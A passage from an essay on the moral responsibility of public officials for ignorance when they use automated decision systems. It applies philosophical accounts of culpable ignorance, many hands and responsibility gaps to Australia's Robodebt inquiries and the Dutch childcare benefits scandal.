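William FitzPatrick rejects the third step. He accepts that blameless ignorance is an excuse, but thinks a person can be to blame for ignorance she never knowingly brought on herself. In his view, she is to blame if one could reasonably have expected her to inform herself, given her abilities and opportunities, and she failed to do so because of a vice such as overconfidence, laziness, dogmatism or incuriosity. His example is Mr Potter, a powerful businessman who treats people ruthlessly and thinks this is merely aggressive business. If Potter thinks so because he is too arrogant to take objections seriously, FitzPatrick blames him for his ignorance and for what he does because of it.

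Neil Levy replies with the argument he uses to excuse moral ignorance. Potter considers the objections irrelevant and doesn't recognize his own arrogance. From his point of view, he has no reason to examine the objections, so he could correct himself only by luck.

Levy's objection is weaker when officials are ignorant of facts. A manager whose job is to approve software usually believes that somebody in her position should find out whether it works. Her own beliefs give her a reason to ask, and her lack of curiosity merely keeps her from acting on it. The objection would still apply to a manager who sincerely thinks that checking is another department's job.

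It can be hard to tell an incurious manager from an overworked one, since neither asked about the system's error rate. The questions they did ask may help. If a manager asked about the savings forecast four times and never about the error rate, lack of time is a poor explanation.

James Montmarquet goes further than FitzPatrick and rejects the second step. He thinks people directly control how carefully they form their beliefs, and therefore control the beliefs too, much as a careful whistler controls both the care and the whistling. Zimmerman replies that whistling is an action, whereas a belief is a state that may or may not result from an action. This dispute matters little for the manager, because opening a test report is an action on either view.

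### Acting while unsure

Alexander Guerrero thinks a person can be to blame for acting while unsure, which conflicts with the first step. Someone with doubts doesn't believe her act is wrong, so by Zimmerman's standard she acts in ignorance. Guerrero would blame her even if her uncertainty is nobody's fault, because people should hold back when they don't know what harm they might do. Philip Robichaud similarly suggests that a person can be to blame if she believed she had sufficient reason to do otherwise, even if she didn't think the reason decisive.

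These views fit office life well, because officials have doubts far more often than they openly defy their consciences. But a defender of the regress argument could say that an official may not know she should hold back when in doubt, and then we would have to look again for an earlier fault.

Officials also can't always avoid doing wrong by declining to act. A caseworker who is unsure about an asylum claim risks a serious wrong whether she grants it or refuses it, and an agency that never recovers an overpayment is failing at part of its job. In such cases, doubt is a reason to find out more, but not a reason to prefer either decision.

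### When an official has a duty to ask

Nobody can investigate everything. As a rough test, an official should inquire if

q × r × H > c

Here q is the probability that something is wrong, r is the chance that an inquiry would reveal it in time to prevent the harm, H is the size of the harm and c is the cost of inquiring. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 2% chance that a new system produces mostly false debts. If it does, the harm would be £1 million, and a check of 200 files would almost certainly reveal the problem. The check is then worth making if it costs less than about £20,000.

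An official's duty to check an automated system can arise long before she believes that anything is wrong. It is usually strongest when she approves the system, because a fault could affect every future case. Later, a lost appeal or a complaint from staff raises the probability that the system is faulty. The duty is also stronger for officials whose job is to check, partly because they can do it more easily and partly because everyone else assumes they have done it.

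The test does not cover an official who has never considered that a system might be wrong, because she has no estimate of q. Zimmerman would excuse her from direct blame, while FitzPatrick would ask why the possibility never occurred to her.

Failing to inquire is different from choosing not to know. A wilfully ignorant official suspects that something is wrong and could easily find out, but avoids doing so because she would rather not know. One sign of this is that she would be dismayed if a colleague gave her the answer. A manager who had only forgotten to ask for the error rate would be glad to have it, while one who had been avoiding it would now have to stop the system or knowingly carry on.

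Even Zimmerman can blame a person for wilful ignorance if she thinks it is wrong to look away, but not if she has persuaded herself that looking away is prudent. Guerrero can blame her even then, because she carries on despite her suspicion.

### How Robodebt made false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of these views because several inquiries have examined what officials knew about it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, wanted to find people who had under-reported their earnings. Its program took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that the reported figure was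 right. If the person didn't, the department demanded repayment of the difference in benefits.

Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and then loses his job. He claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. His income for the year is A$13,000, which the program averages to A$500 a fortnight. To simplify the real rules, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100 in a fortnight. The program then calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights, and the department demands A$2,600 that he does not owe.

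As in Michigan, averaging gave wrong results for people with irregular earnings, and the agency treated a failure to respond as if it settled the matter. In the 2015 pilot, 60% of people had not responded by the time of an internal brief that July. The checks went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people would have needed payslips more than five years old.

The plan was to investigate about 867,000 cases over three years and save an estimated A$1.2 billion, but staff could investigate fewer than 30,000 a year by hand. The planned caseload and savings were possible only if the average stood whenever somebody failed to reply. According to The New Daily (2024), the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2015 and 2019, and was linked to several suicides. In 2020 the government agreed to pay A$1.8 billion in repayments and compensation to settle a class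 action.

### Warnings before and after the start

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy and law. In 2014 its lawyers advised that using averaged income to work out benefits was inconsistent with the legislation, which required officials to assess earnings fortnight by fortnight. In February 2015 a minute to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, recorded the department's view that the scheme would need new legislation. He authorised the two departments to develop the idea.

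On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told her counterpart at Human Services, Malisa Golightly, that officials could not change how they calculated income without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, a general manager under Golightly, told two Social Services officials, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride, that a revised proposal would not involve averaging. He had the wording changed, but the method stayed the same. On 25 March a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that didn't mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

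By then Kimber and McBride had realised that the scheme still used averaging, and had come to accept Human Services' argument that this was lawful. But Kimber seems to have kept some doubts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cites Wilson's evidence that in late 2015 and 2016 Kimber questioned whether they should warn the minister that legislation might be needed.

Warnings increased once the scheme was running at scale. By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning its accuracy and suggesting that it was unlawful. In January 2017, lawyers at Human Services drafted a paper recommending outside advice. Later that month the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, recommended a legal review of the whole process if the department wanted assurance. Golightly wrote that she wasn't sure she wanted to "scare the horses" by seeking external advice, and no review followed. In March,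 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, criticised the scheme's legal basis in a decision. Peter Hanks, a barrister, repeated the criticisms in July.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, however, had concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was consistent with the legislation. The scheme continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were not consistent with it.

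Golightly's reluctance to seek advice looks like wilful ignorance, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks she probably believed that the scheme was lawful. She could have believed this and still avoided advice that might change her mind, or she might only have feared that a request for advice would leak. The Royal Commission did not refer her, so the anti-corruption investigation made no finding on whether her own conduct was corrupt.

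Another episode shows how hiding knowledge can be mistaken for avoiding it. In 2017 the consultancy PwC completed a report that Human Services had commissioned on the scheme, and the department paid the final invoice of A$469,622 without taking delivery. The anti-corruption investigation concluded that Golightly probably made this decision because she feared the report would become public. She and the department's minister had already seen the main findings in a presentation, so refusing the report did not keep them ignorant of those findings.

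By the rough test above, officials clearly had a duty to get independent legal advice from the beginning. Suppose an official in early 2015 thought there was only a 1% chance that averaging was unlawful and that the government would have to repay the money. With A$1.2 billion at stake, it would have been worth spending up to A$12 million to find out. A legal opinion would have cost a tiny fraction of that.

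### The people who believed in it

Human Services had long used averaging as a last resort, when staff had looked for better evidence of someone's earnings and not found enough. Two of the officials who designed the scheme, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, saw no difference in principle between this and averaging because a person hadn't replied. The Royal Commission and the anti-corruption investigation both accept that this belief was honest. The anti-corruption investigation attributes much of what went wrong to their branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law and its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly.

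On the regress argument, Ryman and Britton are to blame for the unlawful debts only if at some point they knew they ought to consult the lawyers and didn't. Guerrero's view gives no grounds to blame them if they had no doubts. FitzPatrick might blame them, since Social Services had objected on legal grounds and a less dogmatic official might have asked why. But the timetable was rushed and staff feared Golightly, so it isn't clear how much of Ryman and Britton's failure came from a vice and how much from the office they worked in.

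A sincere belief that the scheme was lawful would not excuse an official who knew, or could easily have worked out, that it demanded money from people who owed none. Seeing that averaging gives the wrong answer for a man who worked half the year takes no legal training. In 2021 Justice Murphy of the Federal Court, whom the anti-corruption report quotes, wrote that this should have been obvious to the senior officials and ministers responsible.

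### The Royal Commission and the code of conduct

The Royal Commission found in its July 2023 report that the scheme was flawed from the start, broke the rules for calculating income, often produced wrong results and caused suffering. In *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, the ministers Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek quote the Commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

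In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. One was Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services. She had known from the February minute that Social Services thought the scheme needed legislation, and she had received drafts of the Cabinet proposal. The Royal Commission thought it would be an "extraordinary oversight" for someone so senior to miss the change, and concluded that she had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It raised the possibility that Morrison also knew this, or that he "dishonestly refrained from making an obvious inquiry", which would be wilful ignorance.

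In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission finished its own investigation into whether officials had breached their code of conduct. It found that Campbell "knew, or ought to have known" that debts might be inaccurate. The New Daily reports 12 breaches by Campbell, including failures to seek legal advice and to respond adequately to public criticism and whistleblowers' complaints. According to SBS, the commission also named her successor, Renée Leon, but not the ten other public servants it found in breach.

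The phrase "knew, or ought to have known" covers two very different people, one who realises that the department is sending false debts and lets it continue, and one who should have realised but didn't. Zimmerman could directly blame only the first. The second half of the phrase resembles the view from the last section that responsibility requires only that a person could have known. It also fits FitzPatrick's view if the person failed to realise because of incuriosity or something similar. Because of the "or", the finding doesn't establish which of the two Campbell was.

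### What the 2026 investigation found

The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings in March 2026. It decided on the balance of probabilities, but it was looking for dishonesty, not just poor administration. It heard the six people and 33 other witnesses in private over 35 days.

| Person | What the commission concluded they knew or believed | Corrupt conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, Human Services | Knew that averaging was central when he told Social Services otherwise in 2015 | Yes |
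| Serena Wilson, Social Services | Believed for a time after February 2015 that there would be no averaging; knew in 2017 that she was giving the Ombudsman a misleading account | Yes |
| Catherine Halbert, Social Services | Knew of the 2014 advice and had doubts; did not know that the account to the Ombudsman was wrong | No |
| Annette Musolino, Human Services | Believed the legal argument she gave her department's head in 2018 | No |
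| Kathryn Campbell, Human Services | Knew in February 2015 that Social Services wanted legislation; did not notice that the Cabinet proposal was misleading | No |
| Scott Morrison, minister | Knew of the same advice; saw no relevant inconsistency in the proposal | No |

This standard is the closest to Zimmerman's and Rosen's, because it applies to people who did wrong knowingly. Withnell is almost a textbook case of akrasia. The commission thinks that he knew he was being deceitful, and that Golightly's demands had worn him down until he preferred a quieter life to insisting on integrity. But Rosen would excuse a person who sincerely thought that a quiet life justified the lie, whereas the commission asked whether Withnell meant to mislead, not whether he thought it wrong overall.

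The commission thought it possible that by late February 2015 even Withnell mistakenly believed that averaging needed no legislation, because his colleagues had persuaded him. It therefore wasn't satisfied that he intended to mislead the Cabinet committee, though it found that he intended to mislead the officials at Social Services.

In 2017 Wilson left the 2014 legal advice out of her department's first response to the Ombudsman. She then told the Ombudsman that the advice concerned a different proposal, and that Human Services had since adjusted how it would use averaging. The commission found that she knew these statements were misleading, and it based its finding of corruption on the deceit alone. It also criticised her earlier lack of interest in whether Human Services was keeping its promise not to average, which is the sort of incuriosity FitzPatrick has in mind.

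Her deceit helped give other people excuses. Musolino testified that the Ombudsman's report had convinced her that the legal question was settled. In 2018 Musolino told Leon that a longstanding principle allowed officials to decide on the best evidence available, but no such principle exists. The Royal Commission reasoned that an experienced lawyer should have known this, and concluded that Musolino did know. The later investigation rejected that inference, because specialist lawyers in the department had supplied the argument and Leon, also an experienced government lawyer, hadn't noticed the mistake.

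The false principle resembles a real one in Australian law, that officials ordinarily have no duty to look for further evidence before they decide. The commission explained that this might justify refusing a benefit to an applicant who hadn't shown she was entitled to it, but not cutting a benefit or claiming one back. To do either, the department needed good grounds for thinking the person was not entitled to the money, and an unanswered letter was not enough.

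Halbert's position is the one that Guerrero's view fits best. She became responsible for the scheme at Social Services in late 2016 and couldn't see much difference between the averaging in the 2014 advice and the averaging that Human Services defended. She was unsure, so she waited for legal advice and was ready to accept the answer either way. Her doubt gave her a duty to ask, and she seems to have met it. But the advice was wrong, and the Royal Commission found that somebody had pressured the lawyer who wrote it.

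### Not noticing

The two inquiries disagree most clearly about Campbell. The later one accepted that she hadn't noticed the change in the Cabinet proposal. She ran a department of about 34,000 people, had 58 budget proposals to deal with, and was concentrating on costs. She had left the scheme to Golightly and regarded its legality as a matter for Social Services. Finn Pratt, who headed Social Services and was responsible for legal compliance, had missed the problem too.

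Pratt's oversight is good evidence that a senior official could miss the problem honestly, but weak evidence that missing it was reasonable, since Pratt and Campbell might both have been careless. Campbell knew that Social Services thought averaging required legislation and that the savings depended on averaging. If she had put these two facts together in March 2015, she would have had a reason to ask what had changed. Clearing her of deceit does not settle whether she should have done so. The code of conduct finding is consistent with the 2026 finding because it concerns a separate question, whether the debts might be inaccurate.

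The commission also treated the lack of a plausible motive as evidence that Campbell did not intend to mislead. It thought it very unlikely that an official with a long and unblemished record would risk disgrace to please a minister. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people often do wrong for small reasons. Withnell also had a long and distinguished career, and according to the same report he deceived his colleagues because he was exhausted.

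The commission cleared Morrison of dishonesty and, though it didn't need to, also rejected the claim that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. He wasn't a lawyer, his portfolio had 51 proposals that year, and ministers treated a signed proposal as the departments' assurance that they had resolved such issues.

The Royal Commission thought that if he had asked why the legal advice had changed, Wilson would have told him that Human Services had dropped averaging. The later investigation thought he would probably have heard that Social Services now had a "better understanding" of how the scheme complied with the law, and that he could fairly have accepted this. If either is right, asking once would have got him a false assurance, which lowers r in the test above and so weakens his duty to ask. But he needed no legal training to follow up by asking what exactly the department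 now understood better, and that question would have been hard to answer.

### Criticism of the outcome

The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it couldn't use what they had told the investigation, including Withnell's admission that he had always known the proposal involved averaging. The case illustrates Rosen's worry that outsiders can rarely tell whether someone did wrong knowingly. Even with powers to compel answers, the investigators relied heavily on what the two had said about their own states of mind.

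ACOSS (2026), the national body for welfare organisations, called the findings devastating for the hundreds of thousands of people the scheme had harmed. Kate Chaney (2026), an independent MP, welcomed the two findings of corruption but called for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government. A critic in The Point (2026) complained that senior public servants still stonewall parliament and mishandle requests for information.

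The Royal Commission's referrals also took almost two years to lead to an investigation. In April 2024 the anti-corruption commission decided to take no action on any of the six. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six people. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals, and the investigation began in April 2025.

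Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the outcome and said he had relied on and followed his department's advice. He added that history would have been very different if Social Services had not withheld its advice that the scheme required legislation. The department left that advice out of the Cabinet proposal, but the minute he signed in February had already included it.

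Some of the disappointment comes from expecting a test for dishonesty to settle who should have known better. The commission agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of serious maladministration, but pointed out that maladministration is often not corruption. A person who received a false debt may care little about the difference. She can reasonably blame an official who never lied but had been warned that the debts might not be real, had the authority to ask whether they were, and didn't ask.

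## Knowledge divided among many people

When Australian officials planned Robodebt, the lawyers who knew that income averaging conflicted with the law worked in a different department from the people who designed the scheme. Large organisations often divide knowledge this way. One person knows how the software behaves, another knows the rules and a third knows the claimant. When something goes wrong, each can truthfully say that she didn't know enough to prevent it.

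The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the general difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Suppose the benefits agency bought its system from a company. The relevant knowledge might then be divided like this:

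| | Error rate | Law | Claimant's circumstances | Outcome of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows how the system did in tests | No | No | No |
| Buyer | Has read "95% accurate" in a brochure | Only the rules on purchasing | No | No |
| Manager | Knows how common overpayments are, but has not seen the tests | In outline | No | Only how many people appeal |
| Caseworker | No | Yes, for single claims | Yes, as far as the file shows them | No |
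| Appeals officer | No | Yes | Only for people who appeal | Yes |

Nobody in the table knows that three in four flags are wrong. Calculating this takes three figures, and the developer has only two of them, the share of overpaid claims that the system catches and the share of other claims that it wrongly flags. The manager has the third, the share of all claims that contain an overpayment. From the developer's figures alone, the share of flags that are wrong could be almost anything, and the manager's figure doesn't measure the system's performance at all. The two could work out the answer in a short conversation, but neither has any particular reason to start one.

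Each person may also assume that somebody else has checked the system. Suppose four people could test it, and each will do so only if she thinks there is more than a 5% chance that nobody else has. If each of them thinks that any given colleague is 70% likely to have tested it, independently of the others, she puts the chance that none of her three colleagues has at 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, so nobody tests it. With only one colleague, she would put that chance at 30% and test the system herself.

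### Ignorance in a large office

Thompson rejects two common responses to the problem, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He would judge each official by what she contributed to the outcome and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson (2017) adds in *Designing Responsibility* that ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Like Fischer and Tognazzini, he asks only whether she should have foreseen the type of mistake, such as a skipped precaution on an oil rig where the crew has strong incentives to finish quickly.

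By this standard, the division of knowledge excuses fewer people than the table suggests. Test results for one set of claims often don't apply to another, so a competent manager should ask whether they do, even if she knows nothing about these particular tests. The developer could expect buyers to misread "95% accurate". The caseworker has the best excuse, since she couldn't have got the figures without help.

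Thompson admits that this approach has a limit. Even after everyone has received her share of blame, the harm may seem far greater than all the individual faults combined. In the benefits agency, a careless brochure and a question nobody asked could lead to 490 false demands. But a small fault can also cause great harm when only one person is involved, as when a driver glances at her phone, so the mismatch doesn't by itself show that some blame hasn't been assigned.

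### Signing for what others know

How organisations pass information upwards can make the problem worse. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes how selecting, summarising and recombining information can remove qualifications that the original analysts knew about. It predicts that the risk of a badly grounded decision grows with the gap between what the analysts knew and what reaches the person who authorises the decision, even if the analysis is equally good and everyone along the way relies on it sensibly.

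For example, a developer might report that its system wrongly flags 5% of valid claims, and that hardly anyone in the test had several jobs. An analyst shortens this to "95% accurate, with limited testing on irregular earners". The buyer cites only the 95% in a paper, and the manager signs a form describing the system as accurate. Nobody has lied, and each summary is reasonable for its length. But the agency has made the manager responsible for the system without telling her enough for her to be directly to blame for its errors.

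This is a prediction, not an experimental result, though an agency could test it by comparing successive versions of a document. It doesn't excuse every manager, since a manager can ask for the original report. She is more likely to ask if she knows that summaries tend to omit warnings.

### Whether an agency can know what nobody in it knows

A claimant who learns that the agency had all three figures might say that the agency knew most of its flags were wrong. This view has some merit, because nobody in the agency knows everything required to pay a benefit either. One office holds the claimant's bank details, another her rent and a third the current rates, and the agency's procedures combine them into the right payment. If the agency can use what its members know separately when it pays people, it seems odd to deny that it knows what they know separately when it sends people debts. Rubel,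 Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, also point out that people resent groups, and they find it plausible that groups can have reasons for what they do.

The argument against saying the agency knew is that knowledge has to be able to guide a decision. The bank details and the rent reach the same payment program, but the three figures were never combined, so the conclusion that most flags are wrong couldn't guide anyone. The babysitter in the earlier example had once known about the child's allergy, whereas nobody in the agency ever knew that most flags are wrong. On this argument, the agency had the information it needed to reach that conclusion but didn't know it.

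The argument against seems stronger, but it doesn't excuse the agency if responsibility requires only that one could and should have known. The agency could easily have put the figures together. But it can be to blame only if organisations can be blamed at all. Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022), in *Designing for Responsibility*, assume that only the people who represent an organisation can be blamed, in their official roles. Thompson thinks the question has little practical importance. A court can fine an organisation whether or not it is a moral agent, and individuals will bear the cost either way.

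*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a rule that leaves no responsibility unassigned. It gives each party p a share ρ(p, ω) of the responsibility for a harm ω, according to what the party contributed and could reasonably have foreseen. The institution gets the rest:

ρ_inst(ω) = 1 − Σ ρ(p, ω)

The formula in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) gives the agency whatever share of responsibility is left after the manager's and developer's shares are subtracted from 1. If the manager's share of a false debt is 0.5 and the developer's is 0.2, the agency's is 0.3. If nobody could have foreseen anything, the agency's share is 1. This is a sensible way to decide who should pay compensation, but it can't show that the agency is to blame, because the agency would get a share even for a pure accident. Blame also doesn't have to add up to 1, since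 two people who together push a third off a bridge can each be fully to blame.

### Responsibility gaps

In the table, all the knowledge exists, but it is divided among different people. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described cases in which nobody has it. Some machine learning systems change their own rules while they are in use, so their makers and users may be unable to predict what they will do. According to Rubel and colleagues, Matthias thought that nobody has enough control over these systems to be responsible for what they do. His examples include a diagnostic system that wrongly tells many people they have lung cancer.

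A benefits system could change in this way if it retrained itself every month on its caseworkers' decisions. The Dutch childcare benefits model did something similar, according to Sattlegger and colleagues. Even if nobody can predict which claims such a system will flag, the manager can have 200 flags checked each month and stop the system if too many are false. As with the poisoned bottle, not knowing which claimants will suffer doesn't excuse her.

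Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. A gap exists when something that can act but can't be responsible, such as a computer program, does something that nobody else is fully responsible for. The definition also requires that a normal person would have been responsible for doing the same thing.

Responsibility gaps are rarer than false debts. The program isn't acting alone if a caseworker decides whether to confirm each flag, only if the agency removes her and sends the notices automatically. Even when it acts alone, an error may not create a gap. If an employer reports wages for the wrong person, a careful caseworker would have sent the same notice without being to blame, so automation hasn't removed anybody's responsibility. There is a gap only if a person in the system's place would have been at fault, for example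 for ignoring a payslip, and nobody is fully responsible when the system does the same.

Sceptics think somebody is nearly always to blame, because the blame can be traced to whoever put the system into use, much as a drunk driver is to blame for choosing to drink. The comparison fits a manager who approved the system without looking at the tests, but not one who tested it thoroughly and had good reason to approve it, since she did nothing comparable to choosing to drink. Some sceptics would call the remaining false debts blameless harm rather than a gap in responsibility, but this doesn't change the claimant's position.

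Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. This fits the table better than a responsibility gap does, since the developer, the buyer and the manager could each have asked one more question. But abundance may not help a claimant if each responsible person refers her to the next. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous AI systems may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite", which could happen even when many people are to blame.

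### Gaps as faults of design

Schmitz and Bryson think agencies can avoid responsibility gaps. They are especially concerned with "ethics sinks," gaps that people fail to notice because they wrongly treat something, such as an AI system, as the responsible party. People typically make this mistake when they say "the system decided." Schmitz and Bryson deny that current AI systems can be responsible, because responsibility in a bureaucracy depends on people's lasting aversion to penalties such as losing rank or liberty, and an operator can change or delete whatever makes a program respond to a penalty.

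They propose three rules for agencies. Every decision that involves AI should have a clear and just line of accountability to people, who need real discretion and something to lose. Those people must be able to verify that the system is working correctly. An agency should not use AI where it would weaken the faithful application of the law or the long-term stability that a civil service provides.

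As on the reliabilist view, this doesn't require understanding how the system works. In one of their examples, an AI system highlights the points on which two documents disagree, and a person can check the result by reading the documents. A caseworker with enough time can check many flags in the same way, by comparing them with payslips. But she can't check a score that puts the probability of an overpayment at 70%, because the score is consistent with either result. Only somebody who sees hundreds of claims with that score can tell whether about 70% of them contain overpayments. The agency therefore has to give that task to a particular person, because the caseworker can't do it by reviewing individual claims.

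Schmitz and Bryson are too confident that such checking is always feasible in bureaucracies that take in readable laws and produce readable decisions. Amsterdam ran a careful pilot and still couldn't determine whether its welfare model discriminated. But Schmitz and Bryson's main point fits the benefits agency well. The software didn't prevent the manager from seeing the developer's figures, and one line in the contract could have required the company to supply them. They also want people to see any organisation that allows ethics sinks as plainly negligent. If that became the accepted standard, a manager could no longer excuse herself by saying that nobody had told her to ask.

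### Whether a gap can be welcome

Mainz and colleagues assume that responsibility gaps exist and argue that there is some reason to want them. In their main example, a government must choose between officials and an AI system to decide who gets financial help. The two are equally accurate, and both will wrongly refuse some people. Some officials will be responsible for these wrongs if officials decide, but nobody will be if the system decides.

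They think being responsible for a wrong is bad for a person, both in itself and because of the punishment and guilt that may follow. Suppose a woman learns that her daughter Anna and a stranger have both died in a fight, and that one of them attacked the other without justification. Even if nobody else will ever find out who the attacker was, she should hope it wasn't Anna. If so, wrongdoing makes a life go worse even when it has no further consequences for the wrongdoer, and an agency benefits its staff by sparing them the chance to do wrong.

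One objection is that automation also deprives officials of credit for good decisions. Mainz and colleagues answer that avoiding wrong can matter more. They imagine a recruiter who could either judge two applications correctly, or judge three correctly and reject a fourth candidate out of racial prejudice. If a correct decision is worth +10 and a wrong one −10, both options total +20, yet the first seems clearly preferable. But this is weak evidence about which option is better for the recruiter's own life, because people may prefer the first for the rejected candidate's sake.

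The argument has less force in the benefits agency. Caseworkers who don't know the error rate, through no fault of their own, aren't to blame for the false debts now, so automation would spare them little except unfair criticism. Automation would spare careless caseworkers more blame, but giving them fewer files and better information would do that too, and would also help the claimants. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption of equal accuracy, and a caseworker who reads the files could catch many of the 490 false flags.

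Mainz and colleagues claim only that responsibility gaps have some value and accept that it may usually be right to avoid them. A manager who automated decisions so that no caseworker could do wrong would be doing so knowingly, and so would find it hard to deny responsibility for the results.

### Using a system to hide one's part

A manager can also use a system to make others think she isn't responsible when she is. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by analogy with mixing illegal income into the takings of an honest business. In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She could do it herself, but to avoid her colleagues' anger she appoints a committee she knows will vote for abolition. When people complain, she tells them that the committee decided.

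On their definition, a person launders her agency if all of these are true:

1. She is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. She ensures that a system, a process or another person has a causal part in what happens there.
3. She implies that its actions have morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far she caused the results herself.
5. As a result, she doesn't adequately account for things she is responsible for.

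The last condition distinguishes the head of department from one who appoints the same committee because she believes in democratic decisions. The second head is responsible for setting up a fair procedure, and she can explain openly why she did it.

Their example from government is the Houston school district, which was responsible for hiring and firing. It used the secret scores, which it never checked, to decide which teachers to dismiss as ineffective, and it defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But progress also depends on much besides the teacher, and in 2014 the American Statistical Association said that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on test scores. The district therefore gave dismissed teachers an explanation that the scores couldn't support, and it didn't explain its own decision to treat pupils' progress as a measure of teaching.

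An official who launders a decision through an automated system keeps other people from seeing what she did and why. She may know everything about the system, whereas an honestly ignorant official lacks a fact she needed. An official's answers can help to show which she is. A manager who says "I approved it, and I never asked how often it was wrong" admits her ignorance and accounts for her decision. One who says "the system found an overpayment" directs the claimant's questions to a system that can't answer them.

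An official can present a system's results as reliable without knowing whether they are right, as the Houston district did with its scores. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether someone can launder her agency unintentionally. If she can, she would seem less to blame than someone who does it deliberately, but the dismissed teacher would have just as much trouble getting a proper explanation.

Blaming a responsibility gap can be a form of laundering. Rubel and colleagues imagine a manufacturer that sells a learning toy without fully testing it. The toy injures a child, and the company says nobody could have predicted what the toy would learn. That may be true, but the company could have foreseen that a heavy, mobile and unpredictable toy might knock over a toddler.

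Officials can use a score and still take responsibility for the decision. In Wisconsin, a judge sentencing a man called Loomis referred to his risk score but also gave independent reasons, and the state's supreme court held that such scores need this kind of support. Rubel and colleagues think this avoids laundering, though they admit that a judge could invent reasons to fit the score. A caseworker could do the same with a flag, which is another reason to have her record her own view before she sees the flag.

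### Designing jobs around knowledge

Sattlegger and colleagues want agencies to settle these questions before a system causes harm. In their method, designers first list what each person must do. An official has to carry out her task, avoid harming people while she does it, and check from time to time that the process still works. She may also have to supervise others, and she may have what van den Hoven had earlier proposed as a meta-task responsibility, a duty to make a task possible. For each duty, the designers then ask whether the person understands its moral significance, is free to act on it, and knows enough to foresee the consequences of her actions.

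Not everyone needs to know everything. In the benefits agency, the developer would need to know how common overpayments are and that a flag can lead directly to a debt. The manager would need to know what share of flags are right and the results of appeals. The caseworker would need the reason for the flag and enough time to check it, and the appeals officer would need someone to notify when the same mistake kept happening.

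Sattlegger and colleagues applied the method to the Dutch childcare benefits model, using published reports. Staff who checked the applications the model selected saw a total risk score but not what had produced it, and they couldn't choose whether to investigate. The researchers found no sign that anyone had evaluated the model and redesigned it as a result. When staff objected to the harm the recovery procedure was doing, the department's legal advice was that it was merely applying the law, and the staff's concerns went unresolved.

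Some decisions required knowledge that nobody had. The service automatically labelled parents who had to repay more than €3,000 as having acted with intent or gross negligence, although no official had looked into what they intended. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people got this label from 2012 to 2019, and 94% of the labels turned out to be wrong.

Applicants lacked knowledge too. The model stopped using nationality in October 2018 because it no longer predicted much. Its predictive value had apparently fallen because the tax authority had published information on its website in more languages and people were making fewer mistakes. This suggests that nationality had been predictive partly because the website offered information in too few languages.

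The researchers concluded that they couldn't satisfactorily divide the blame among individuals, because the organisation had never given people the conditions they needed to be responsible. This goes further than their evidence allows, because the reports they used often didn't separate one official's part from another's, as they acknowledge. The later parliamentary inquiry had testimony from individuals and could show, for example, that Sandra Palmen's superiors received her warning and didn't act on it. Bad design probably excuses many of the junior staff, but it doesn't show that nobody was to blame.

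Thompson also proposes that an organisation appoint particular people to oversee its structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, everyone will know whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the harm. In the benefits agency, such a person would be responsible for bringing together the developer's figures and the manager's. This involves one more person, but gives that person a precise task, so nobody can assume that a colleague is doing it.

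The overseer must be independent enough to criticise the agency and know enough to see what is wrong with it. As Thompson points out, these requirements can conflict. Much of that knowledge comes from years inside an organisation and from friends who still work there. An overseer who hears about the false debts from a friend in the manager's office may find it hard to report the manager.

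## What the law requires officials to know

An agency can choose whether to appoint the overseer Thompson describes, but some other duties may be mandatory. Several governments now have rules on what people must be able to know when they make decisions with automated systems. Many of these rules depend on whether a person or a system made the decision, which courts have found hard to determine.

### Whose decision it is

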